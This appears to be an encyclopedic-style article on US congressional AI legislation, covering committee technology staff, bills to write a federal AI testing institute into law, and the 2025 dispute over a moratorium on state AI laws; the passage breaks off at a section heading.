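# AI legislation in the Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce Committees: the technology staff, the bills and the view of frontier risk

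## The two committees and their technology staff

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Senate Commerce) and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce handle much of US technology law. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made artificial intelligence a political subject, both committees held hearings on it and their members wrote bills about it. Much of the debate since then has been about a permanent federal institute for testing AI models, a federal override of state AI laws (preemption), and the danger posed by the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI).

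Staff do much of the writing for congressional hearings and bills. Each committee has two staffs. The majority staff work for the chair, who comes from the party that controls the chamber, and the minority staff work for the ranking member, the senior member from the other party. On each side, a few lawyers or policy aides handle technology bills. They can be called "technology counsel", though their job titles vary a good deal.

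### What each committee controls

Much of Senate Commerce's claim on AI comes from its jurisdiction over the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Department of Commerce that writes technical standards and houses the government's AI testing body. That body began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2023 Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, compared its role in AI to its role in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 semiconductor law, because it had primary jurisdiction over both the department and NIST, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Maria Cantwell (D-WA) Preps Legislation to Address AI-Manipulated* (2023). Early the next year she said the committee's next job was to carry out the Commerce and NIST parts of President Biden's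 executive order on AI, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Committees Take Lead After Schumer Wraps Up AI Forums* (2024).

In the House, NIST belongs to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, not Energy and Commerce. When Axios profiled Republican AI staffers in 2023, the House aide who covered NIST was Cate Johnson, who ran the staff of a Science subcommittee. Energy and Commerce came to AI through privacy, consumer protection, telecommunications and electricity. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, said in its hearing record *AI in the Everyday* (2025) that the committee's jurisdiction "covers almost every layer of the AI tech stack", from power supply through fiber and wireless networks to the data itself.

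Because the two committees' jurisdictions differ, a bill to put an AI testing institute into law can go through Senate Commerce while its House companion goes to Science, and Energy and Commerce may never consider it. Both committees handle privacy, and in 2024 their chairs, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers (Guthrie's predecessor), worked together to produce the American Privacy Rights Act. The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws began in Energy and Commerce in 2025.

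Senate Commerce has jurisdiction over far more AI bills than any other Senate committee. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, put its share at about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the 2025–26 Congress. The next two committees had 16 and 9 percent. These figures count trivial and serious bills equally. More than three-fifths of the Senate's AI bills are with other committees, a point that comes up again in the argument for a new committee.

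Cantwell chaired Senate Commerce until January 2025, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was ranking member from 2023. They swapped roles when Republicans took the Senate, and Cruz has chaired the committee since. In the House, where Republicans held the majority throughout, McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, chaired Energy and Commerce from January 2023 to January 2025, and Guthrie succeeded her. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, was ranking member under both.

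### From draft to floor

A bill usually starts as a policy aim in a member's office or on the committee staff. Counsel outline the bill, then work with the nonpartisan lawyers in their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel to write the statutory text. They show drafts to agencies, companies, advocacy groups and, if the sponsor wants a bipartisan bill, the other party's staff. Experienced counsel also draft with committee referral in mind, because a bill that gives a new duty to NIST will normally go to Senate Commerce, while one that gives the same duty to the Department of Homeland Security may well go to another committee.

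The chair then decides whether the subject gets a hearing. Counsel look for witnesses, write the background memo and prepare questions for their members, including written ones that witnesses answer afterwards. Four witnesses testified at a July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). Cruz sent written questions to all four and Cantwell to three, and other senators sent more. The questions appear under the senators' names, even if staff wrote them.

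Most bills never reach a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber. In the days before a markup, counsel for the two sides try to agree on a substitute text and sort through the amendments that members have filed. During a House markup, counsel also answer members' questions about what a clause would do. The chair decides when to hold a markup but can't guarantee the votes to pass a bill. In June 2024 Cantwell called off the markup of her bill on radio spectrum at the last minute. Cablefax, a trade publication, counted this as the third cancellation and reported a fourth within a week.

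If the vote succeeds, the committee reports the bill to its chamber, often with a written report that explains each section, gives a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office and includes any dissenting views. Counsel write most of the report. It has no legal force of its own, but agencies and some judges consult it to work out what Congress meant, so an aide's wording can affect how they interpret the law years later.

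On the floor, a House majority can pass a bill alone, but most Senate bills need either the consent of every senator or 60 votes to end debate. In March 2026, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to pass any national AI law, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Cantwell therefore still mattered after she lost the chair, and the newsletter described her as the lead Democratic negotiator in both of the 2025 fights over state AI laws. During this stage, counsel answer other offices' objections and reconcile the text with the other chamber's version. A bill that has not passed both chambers when the two-year Congress ends must start again. Kraus counted only one major AI bill that Congress had passed between ChatGPT's release and January 2026, and Cruz had steered it.

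### Who held the posts

Printed Senate hearings list a few senior committee staff at the front, while House hearing records name every aide in the room. The record of the June 2025 hearing where Guthrie described his committee's reach names 22 people (13 from the majority and 9 from the minority), two of them interns. None had "artificial intelligence" in their title. Counsel for communications, consumer protection or the whole committee handled AI along with their other work.

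Among House Republicans, Kate O'Connor Harper, whom Guthrie named chief counsel for communications and technology, had already served that subcommittee for five years, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Guthrie Announces House Committee on Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Chief Counsels*. Before that she was chief of staff at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, where she worked on spectrum and broadband policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Commerce Committee Staff Updates for 119th Congress* reported that Robert Smith had been promoted to general counsel. On the Democratic side, AI & Tech Brief identified Ali Nouri, Cantwell's senior policy director, as likely to lead her AI negotiations. Nouri had worked in the Biden administration on legislative affairs and in the White House science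 office. An earlier Cantwell aide, John Beezer, appears in Axios' *Hill staffers chart path for AI legislation* (2024).

| Staff | Name | Post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Democratic | Lila Harper Helms | Staff director | July 2024 and March 2026 |
| Senate Commerce, Democratic | Jonathan Hale | General counsel | July 2024 |
| Senate Commerce, Democratic | John Beezer | Senior adviser to Cantwell | February 2024 |
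| Senate Commerce, Democratic | Ali Nouri | Senior policy director to Cantwell | March 2026 |
| Senate Commerce, Republican | Brad Grantz | Republican staff director | July 2024 |
| Senate Commerce, Republican | Liam McKenna | General counsel | July 2024 |
| Senate Commerce, Republican | Robert Smith | General counsel | 2025–26 Congress |
| Energy and Commerce, Republican | Megan Jackson | Staff director | June 2025 |
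| Energy and Commerce, Republican | Joel Miller | Chief counsel | June 2025 |
| Energy and Commerce, Republican | Kate O'Connor Harper | Chief counsel, communications and technology | June 2025 |
| Energy and Commerce, Republican | John Lin | Senior counsel, communications and technology | June 2025 |
| Energy and Commerce, Democratic | Tiffany Guarascio | Minority staff director | June 2025 |
| Energy and Commerce, Democratic | Parul Desai | Minority chief counsel, communications and technology | June 2025 |

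It remains unclear who led on AI for Cruz and for McMorris Rodgers. Somebody on each committee's staff did this work, but the 2023 Axios profile of Republican AI staffers includes nobody from either staff, and absence from a journalist's list is poor evidence about who led. The profile does include Dan Cheever, who handled Senate Commerce business for Todd Young of Indiana, one of the committee's Republican members. A general counsel supervises every subject the committee covers, so the title alone does not make Smith or McKenna the AI lead. Harper is a partial answer for the House, since her five years include McMorris Rodgers's time as chair, but privacy and consumer protection went through a different subcommittee.

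Staff can also influence AI policy without holding a committee title. In 2023 the Democratic effort ran largely through the office of Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader. Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023) opens with two of his aides, Michael Kuiken and Jon Cardinal. For House Republicans in 2026, AI & Tech Brief named two policy leads from outside the Energy and Commerce staff: Cyrus Artz, who worked for Speaker Mike Johnson, and Bijan Koohmaraie, who worked for Majority Leader Steve Scalise.

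### Votes, speeches and staff drafts

A committee takes a position only when it votes, and the position is the text it votes for. Members who back a bill in markup may disagree about why, and some vote yes only to keep it moving. Press coverage often treats a committee, its chair and its staff as if they shared one opinion, which leads to mistakes.

A chair's statements express that member's own views. In her opening statement at the July 2024 hearing, Cantwell argued for the privacy bill she had written with McMorris Rodgers. Minutes later, Cruz said the bill was "not the solution" and gave too much power to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Both statements appear in the same official volume under the committee's name, though the committee had adopted neither. The committee's website can cause the same confusion because it hosts Republican and Democratic press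 releases under one masthead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) looks at a glance like committee policy, but the framework was Cantwell's own, and she was then in the minority.

Staff work is the hardest to attribute, because an aide's draft normally goes out under a member's name. An exception is a report on NASA budget cuts that Cantwell released in September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic News* called it a staff report, so it is fair to credit the minority staff with the text. Aides also occasionally speak in public. Beezer told the State of the Net conference in February 2024 that Schumer was preparing an AI position paper that could act as a "starting gun" for legislation. That remark was about timing and reveals little about what Beezer or Cantwell wanted in a bill. Reporters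 sometimes credit a draft to a named person. The Axios profile did so with Hallie Coyne, an aide to Representative Rob Wittman who helped write a bill on military autonomy, but Coyne worked for neither committee. For most AI bills in the two committees, the sponsors are on record, but who wrote a particular clause is a guess.

### Trips, seminars and fellowships

If counsel shape bills, it matters who teaches them about AI. The most pointed criticism concerns a three-day trip to Austin, Texas, in May 2026. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), published by the investigative site Sludge, reported that the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to the trade group for large technology companies, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The group included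 senior counsels from the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The companies were lobbying at the time for a federal law to override state AI rules.

Four days after the group got home, two members of Energy and Commerce, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft that would bar new state AI regulation for three years. The trade group praised it and the watchdog Public Citizen attacked it. The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the draft, because most of a text that long must have existed before the aides left. The draft also included twice-yearly outside safety audits for large AI developers, which go beyond the voluntary standards that Shaw says the industry wanted. A more plausible worry is a slower influence that is harder to measure. Counsel who meet company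 executives over dinner will find it easy to call them when a clause needs checking, and may not know anyone to call on the other side.

University seminars raise the issue in a milder form. In April 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a three-day course on AI for congressional staff, with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private charity. A legislative clerk from the Energy and Commerce communications subcommittee attended, and the House Ethics Committee's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) puts the cost of the clerk's travel, lodging, meals and extras at about $1,220. MIT faculty taught most of the sessions, which covered how AI models work and where they fail, and then cybersecurity, energy, health and jobs. The program also had some political content, including a dinner talk titled "Securing U.S. AI Dominance". The invitation list covered much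 of the House's legislative staff. A copy attached to another aide's approval letter from Guest and DeSaulnier (2025), the chair and ranking member of the Ethics Committee, includes Desai, the Democrats' chief counsel for communications and technology, but doesn't show whether Desai attended.

House rules on privately funded travel rely mainly on disclosure. The Ethics Committee must approve a trip in advance. The aide has to explain how the trip relates to official duties, the employing member has to certify that it will not look like the use of public office for private gain, and both aide and sponsor file accounts afterwards. If the sponsor employs a registered lobbyist, the aide must also justify a second night of lodging. These rules let outsiders see who paid for what, but they don't balance the views an aide hears.

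Fellowships place people in members' offices. In 2023 Duncan Wright, a mathematician on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, was helping Young's office research policy options and draft legislation. Agencies also lend staff, and the Democratic team at the June 2025 hearing included an employee on loan from the Federal Communications Commission. Cruz has objected to similar arrangements in the executive branch. In July 2024, Cablefax reported, he asked whether agencies were using temporary staff funded by large technology companies to set the administration's AI policy. That is a fair question, and it applies to congressional offices too.

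The defense of these seminars and trips is that staff have to learn the subject somewhere. Few committee lawyers have trained as engineers, the technology changes within months, and Congress closed its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A counsel who has never seen how developers test a model is likely to write a poor clause about testing. This seems a good argument for seminars like MIT's, but a weaker one for trips that companies pay for while lobbying the same staff, since aides could learn the same material from someone with less at stake. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has proposed reviving the office, which would let staff learn from experts employed by Congress.

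### The 2027 handover and the select committee

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will gain subpoena power when they take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Cantwell and Pallone, as ranking members, are next in line to chair the two committees. The majority also gets the larger share of committee staff and money, so staff such as Nouri and Desai, if they stay, will write the initial drafts instead of responding to Republican ones. Contested bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper (2026) put the party's likely ceiling there at 56 seats, which would leave it at least four votes short.

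That figure comes from a letter that John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, sent on November 19 to Schumer and Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader. The letter also proposed a Select Committee on AI, a special panel outside the standing committees, with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, had reported the same request from Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico in September. The Benton Institute's *Chair Cantwell Announces Senate Commerce Committee Leadership for the 118th Congress* lists Luján as chair of the communications subcommittee and Hickenlooper as chair of the one for consumer protection and data security. So both senators who proposed moving some AI work elsewhere had done that work under Cantwell.

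Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee, on the ground that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, Newsweek). Kraus's count supports that premise, since most AI bills already go to committees other than Commerce. It also suggests that a new panel would have to take any real authority from existing chairs, who are unlikely to give it up gladly. Hickenlooper wrote only that a select committee could "complement" the existing ones. Some select committees can only investigate and recommend, while others, such as the Senate's intelligence committee, can send bills to the floor. His letter leaves open which kind he wants, and that is the choice that matters for Senate Commerce. A panel that only investigates would compete with Cantwell for witnesses and attention, while one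 that could also report bills might take over the NIST legislation, including any successor to the Future of AI Innovation Act, the bill to write a testing institute into law.

On November 20 the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set guardrails quickly. Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The week before, his spokesperson had told Newsweek that Schumer had worked for months on an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs and others in the caucus. The statement did not mention a new committee.

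## Writing a federal AI testing institute into law

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI. Congress did not create the institute, so a later commerce secretary could rename it, shrink it or close it. On April 18, 2024, Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have written the institute into law. Senate Commerce approved the bill that July, but it never reached a floor vote. A second version went to the committee in February 2026.

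### What a statute would change

Codifying the institute means writing it into statute. Only another act of Congress could then abolish it, although an administration opposed to it could still leave its jobs unfilled. The law would also set the institute's duties, which the commerce secretary now decides, and could authorize money for it. An authorization is permission to fund a program, often up to a stated sum. The appropriations committees then decide each year how much to provide, if any. They can also fund a body that no law has authorized. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the institute's successor up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But House rules let members object to unauthorized spending, which makes such funding less secure.

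The institute would not have been a regulator. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the April text and the committee's later rewrite, and both deny NIST's director any new enforcement authority. Neither version requires anyone to give information to the testing program, so a developer could have declined to submit a model. The institute also could not have stopped the release of a model that did badly in testing, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market.

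### The 2024 text and the committee's rewrite

In both versions, the institute's core mission was to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its staff would support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and blue-teaming, in which they look for vulnerabilities and help the owner fix them. They would also develop ways to label and detect AI-generated content, check whether existing tests of AI systems work, and publish security guidance for people who maintain the systems that train models. They would contribute to voluntary "consensus-based" technical standards, which companies, academics and others agree on through standards organizations.

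The bill also set up testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing) with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The laboratories have supercomputers and staff cleared for weapons work, which NIST mostly lacks. The testbed program had to prioritize security threats, including autonomous hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and could use classified facilities to test for them. Developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, could volunteer their models for testing.

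The bill would have federal officials seek coalitions with like-minded governments to align AI standards. The April text included agreements between governments to help apply AI safety standards worldwide. The rewrite replaced that aim with supporting standards led by the private sector and getting American standards adopted internationally. The bill also covered 20 public datasets for training and testing AI, prize competitions, and a study of federal rules that hold back AI innovation.

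| | April 2024 text | Committee's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Place in law | Free-standing section | New section of NIST's own statute |
| Deadline to set up the institute | One year | 90 days |
| Functions listed | 20 | 7 |
| Leadership | A director who reports to the head of NIST | No clause on a director's appointment |
| Companies' confidential information | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose, an exemption from public records requests, and limits on who may see it |
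| Testbeds | NIST leads; no end date | NIST and the Energy Department lead jointly; program ends after seven years |
| China | No clause | Ineligible for the standards coalitions until it meets its trade commitments |

The rewrite's shorter list of functions does not limit the institute to those seven, because the text says its functions "include" them, whereas the April list was complete. The deletions matter more. The committee removed the institute's duties to research how to measure the safety of models, regularly evaluate their capabilities and help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm. It also changed "safe development" to "reliable and secure development", and the word "safety" now appears in the institute's name but not in its list of duties. The sponsors may well have given up safety language to keep Republican votes. But the rewrite kept the weapons hazards in the testbed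 program and added a reference to pandemics and biological weapons to the clause on models trained on biological data.

S. 4178 would have made the institute permanent and given it duties, but neither version of the bill authorized a sum for the institute itself. The rewrite would have let NIST transfer up to $1.25 million a year to a new nonprofit that could raise private money for its work. That amount is tiny compared with the cost of testing frontier models.

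The printed rewrite merges the sponsors' substitute with the amendments senators added to it and does not show whose staff made most of these changes. The Senate Commerce Committee also published a section-by-section summary of the April bill. Staff normally write such summaries, but this one describes the clauses without explaining the choices behind them.

### From the May markup to the end of the Congress

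The bill started with support from both parties. The printed version lists nine senators, including four Republicans (Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds) and Schumer, who then controlled the Senate's schedule. It was scheduled for a committee markup in May but was taken off the agenda. More than 45 organizations signed a letter backing the bill, and at the end of July OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies endorsed it, the AI newsletter Transformer reported.

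The committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so it is weak evidence of how much support the bill had. Cantwell did not report the bill to the Senate until December 18. The printed bill has no report number, which suggests that the committee never filed a written report. The bill died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, 16 days after Cantwell reported it.

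### Cruz's amendment on equity

Cruz won several amendments at the markup. The one that drew the most attention became section 304 of the rewrite. It would have required the president to issue a directive on AI to every federal agency, not just the institute, within seven days of the bill becoming law. The directive would have barred any rule, policy or guidance that requires, recommends or encourages any of 13 listed ideas.

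The first nine ideas closely follow the "divisive concepts" that President Trump barred from federal training in a 2020 executive order, such as the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist. The other four concern AI directly. Agencies could not recommend that developers design systems to prevent disparate impacts, which are worse outcomes for a protected group, whether intended or not. They could not encourage changes to training data for that purpose, or assessments of disparate impact before a system goes into use. They also could not promote federal review of training data to make sure a system matches an agency's view of bias or misinformation.

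Section 304 would have affected work that NIST had already done. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, lists managing harmful bias as a feature of trustworthy AI. A statistician can measure whether a hiring model rejects more women than men without taking a view on what should be done about it. But under section 304, an agency that advised companies to run that check for the sake of equity would have violated the directive.

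The amendment did not stop Democrats on the committee from letting the bill through, and Cantwell reported it with section 304 intact. The amendment may even have helped get the bill past Cruz. It probably made the bill harder to pass on the floor, though there was no floor vote to test this. So little time was left that one senator's objection could have kept the bill from passing as a standalone measure, and Democrats who cared about civil rights enforcement had a good reason to object to section 304.

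Section 305 of the rewrite also looks like Cruz's work. It required agencies to certify that temporary fellows working on AI would not perform inherently governmental functions, and it required inspectors general to audit who was paying the fellows. Cruz had complained about such fellows earlier the same month.

### The companion bills and the House version

The committee approved several other AI bills at the July markup, all but one by voice vote:

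- The CREATE AI Act would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives academics access to computing power and data. It passed 19–7, the only one of these bills with recorded opposition.
- The VET AI Act would have had NIST write guidelines for outside evaluators who check how companies develop and test their systems.
- The TEST AI Act would have had NIST and the Energy Department build testbeds for evaluating AI systems.
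- The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act went furthest towards regulation. NIST would have recommended guardrails for "high-impact" systems, and companies deploying "critical-impact" AI would have had to carry out detailed risk assessments.

None of these became law. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent, went through the same markup in a block of mostly uncontroversial bills. Congress passed it the next year, after Cruz reintroduced it. The Act addressed a harm that voters already understood, and it didn't require a new institution.

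In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved its own institute bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), also by voice vote. It would have established a "center" to keep the United States ahead in researching and evaluating the robustness, resilience and safety of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The House bill left "safety" out of its title but included it in the center's work, while the Senate rewrite had done roughly the opposite.

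The House text amended the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Senate text amended NIST's own statute. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, found that the bills also differed on who would set up the new body. The House bill named the under secretary of commerce for standards and technology. The Senate bill named "the Director" without defining the term in that section, and elsewhere used it for the head of the National Science Foundation. The ambiguity was worth fixing but mattered little in practice, since the under secretary is also NIST's director. The two committees wanted much the same thing, and differences like these would not have delayed an agreement for long.

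### New names and a new bill

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) described the change as reflecting the new administration's direction. If S. 4178 had passed, Lutnick would have needed Congress to change the statutory name, but he could still have redirected much of the work because the bill left NIST wide discretion over which standards to pursue.

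Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026 as S. 3952, with Young now the lead sponsor. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) follows the layout of the 2024 rewrite but replaces the Safety Institute with CAISI. It keeps the audits of temporary fellows, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, which lists the last action as a "star print", or corrected reprint, ordered on March 19. Another tracker, Modern Action, showed the bill still in committee at the end of August with no newer action, and it has apparently not moved since. Unless both chambers pass it by January 3, 2027, it will lapse as its predecessor did, though Cantwell may then be able to schedule the next markup herself.

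The House has gone further. Its Science Committee reported that it voted 29–0 on June 25, 2026 for Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). The bill would codify the center under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. Unlike S. 4178, it includes a budget of $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin of Texas, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the figure should perhaps be higher still, but he wanted to settle it later so that it would not endanger the bill.

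By November the center appears to have changed its name again, without any legislation. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

### The case for codifying, and the objections

Supporters of a statute start from the claim that the government needs its own people who can measure what AI systems do, because otherwise it has to rely on developers' accounts of their own products. Babin connected the center with protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. In a collection of endorsements from Sen. Todd Young's office, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the 2026 bill would help with national security risks and promote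 American AI abroad. Cruz was unconvinced in 2024, telling the July markup that the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that well-connected companies were hyping them. That is a reasonable objection to a law built around extinction, but S. 4178 was mostly about security, synthetic content and better tests, which are useful even if Cruz was right about existential danger.

Supporters also have to show that the job needs a law, since the institute already existed without one. This was the weakest part of their case in 2024, but two changes of name and the informal reporting line have since made it much stronger. A statute might not have prevented all of this. The April 2024 text had the institute's director report directly to the head of NIST, which would at least have given staff a rule to cite when the White House called, but the committee's rewrite left that clause out. Permanence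 would also be of little use without money. A legally secure center with $10 million a year could test far fewer models than a well-funded one that the next secretary might close.

Many conservatives fear that voluntary standards will turn into regulation, but the free-market R Street Institute's *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation* called the 2024 bill a commendable step toward secure AI development. The ban on new enforcement powers is a strong safeguard against the testing institute itself becoming a regulator, but it does not stop Congress or another agency from making the institute's standards compulsory later. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, approved on the same day, paired NIST's technical work with duties on companies. In October 2026 Cantwell proposed using NIST standards as the basis for mandatory testing and audits, with possible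 civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Those who predicted mission creep therefore had a point about where the sponsors might go next, though each of those steps needs a new law, which opponents could vote against.

A related worry is that officials will slip their politics into guidance that looks technical. Cruz proposed Section 304 to prevent this. One part of it is sound, because no agency should review training data to make sure a model agrees with the government. The rest is harder to defend on Cruz's own terms, because it would have replaced one administration's preferences on race and sex with a different set and made them legally binding on NIST's scientists. A narrower clause could have limited the institute to measurement and left companies and legislators to decide what to do about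 the results.

The opposite objection is that a voluntary body is too weak for severe risks, because a developer with a dangerous model has the most reason to keep it away from testers. The 2024 rewrite would also have let a company decide which of the material it handed over was confidential, and only the company and the institute could then see that material. The bill left open whether the institute's own findings about it were covered. If they were, staff who found that a model could help someone make a pathogen might have been unable to show the details to the Department of Homeland Security. Secrecy is also a problem outside the bill. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Without it, outsiders can't judge how demanding the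 tests are.

This seems a good reason to go beyond S. 4178, but a poor reason to leave the institute without a statute. Mandatory testing would need reliable tests and people who know how to run them, and a voluntary institute is one way to develop both. The risk is that Congress codifies the institute instead of passing stronger rules, or trades codification for something else. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would both codify the institute and block many state AI laws. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

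## Blocking state AI laws and waiving federal rules

Since 2025, the two committees have argued more about preemption, the federal override of state law, than about any other AI question, because states have passed AI laws much faster than Congress has.

Congress can override state AI laws in several ways. It can replace state rules with a national standard, either a ceiling that states can't exceed or a floor that lets them go further. It can impose a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their laws for a fixed period without putting a federal rule in their place. Or it can make federal grants conditional, so that states lose money if they keep their laws. Congress used this method in 1984 to get the drinking age raised to 21, withholding highway funds from states that refused.

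### The ten-year moratorium in the House

On May 11, 2025, Guthrie released his committee's part of the Republicans' budget bill. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the section also barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The ban covered both existing and new laws.

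States could still have kept laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI, such as laws that sped up permits. They could also have kept general laws that treated AI like any other technology, so an ordinary fraud statute would still have applied to a company that used a chatbot to cheat people. The version the House later passed also exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties. But a state could not have enforced a civil law written for AI, such as one requiring employers to check hiring software for bias.

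The committee marked up the bill on May 13 and 14. An amendment to remove the moratorium failed, and the committee approved the package 30–24 on party lines. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers". Obernolte, who later wrote the 2026 draft with Trahan, defended it by arguing that Congress should regulate AI and "needs to get its act together". Although the ban was to last ten years, he added that "no one wants this to go on for ten years", which suggests that he saw it as a way to hold the states off until Congress acted. Obernolte often gets credit for helping to draft the clause, though the text lists no author.

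Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024, and Hendrix noted that Cruz used the same phrase at a Senate Commerce hearing the week before the House markup. Cruz asked four technology executives at the hearing whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wasn't sure what the phrase meant but that "one federal approach" sounded good, and the others agreed.

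On May 21 an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation, with Thierer among the witnesses. The full committee had already approved the moratorium. The House passed the budget bill the next morning, 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

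### How the Senate came to remove it

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and setting it aside takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws has little to do with federal spending. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, thought the modernization money was included to connect the two, Hendrix reported. Republicans could argue that conflicting state laws would slow the government's purchases of AI.

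In June Cruz tied the ban more directly to federal money by making it a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending internet service. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Cruz said only $500 million in new money was at stake, but Cantwell argued his wording put the whole fund at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked him to clarify the wording.

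Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried instead about her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. The exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell objected that this qualification would undo the exemptions, and called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Her objection was strong, because a law that makes a chatbot company verify its users' ages is a burden, and the company's lawyers would have argued in court that it was an undue one.

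Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. But the vote shows that few senators wanted to be on record defending a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

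### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

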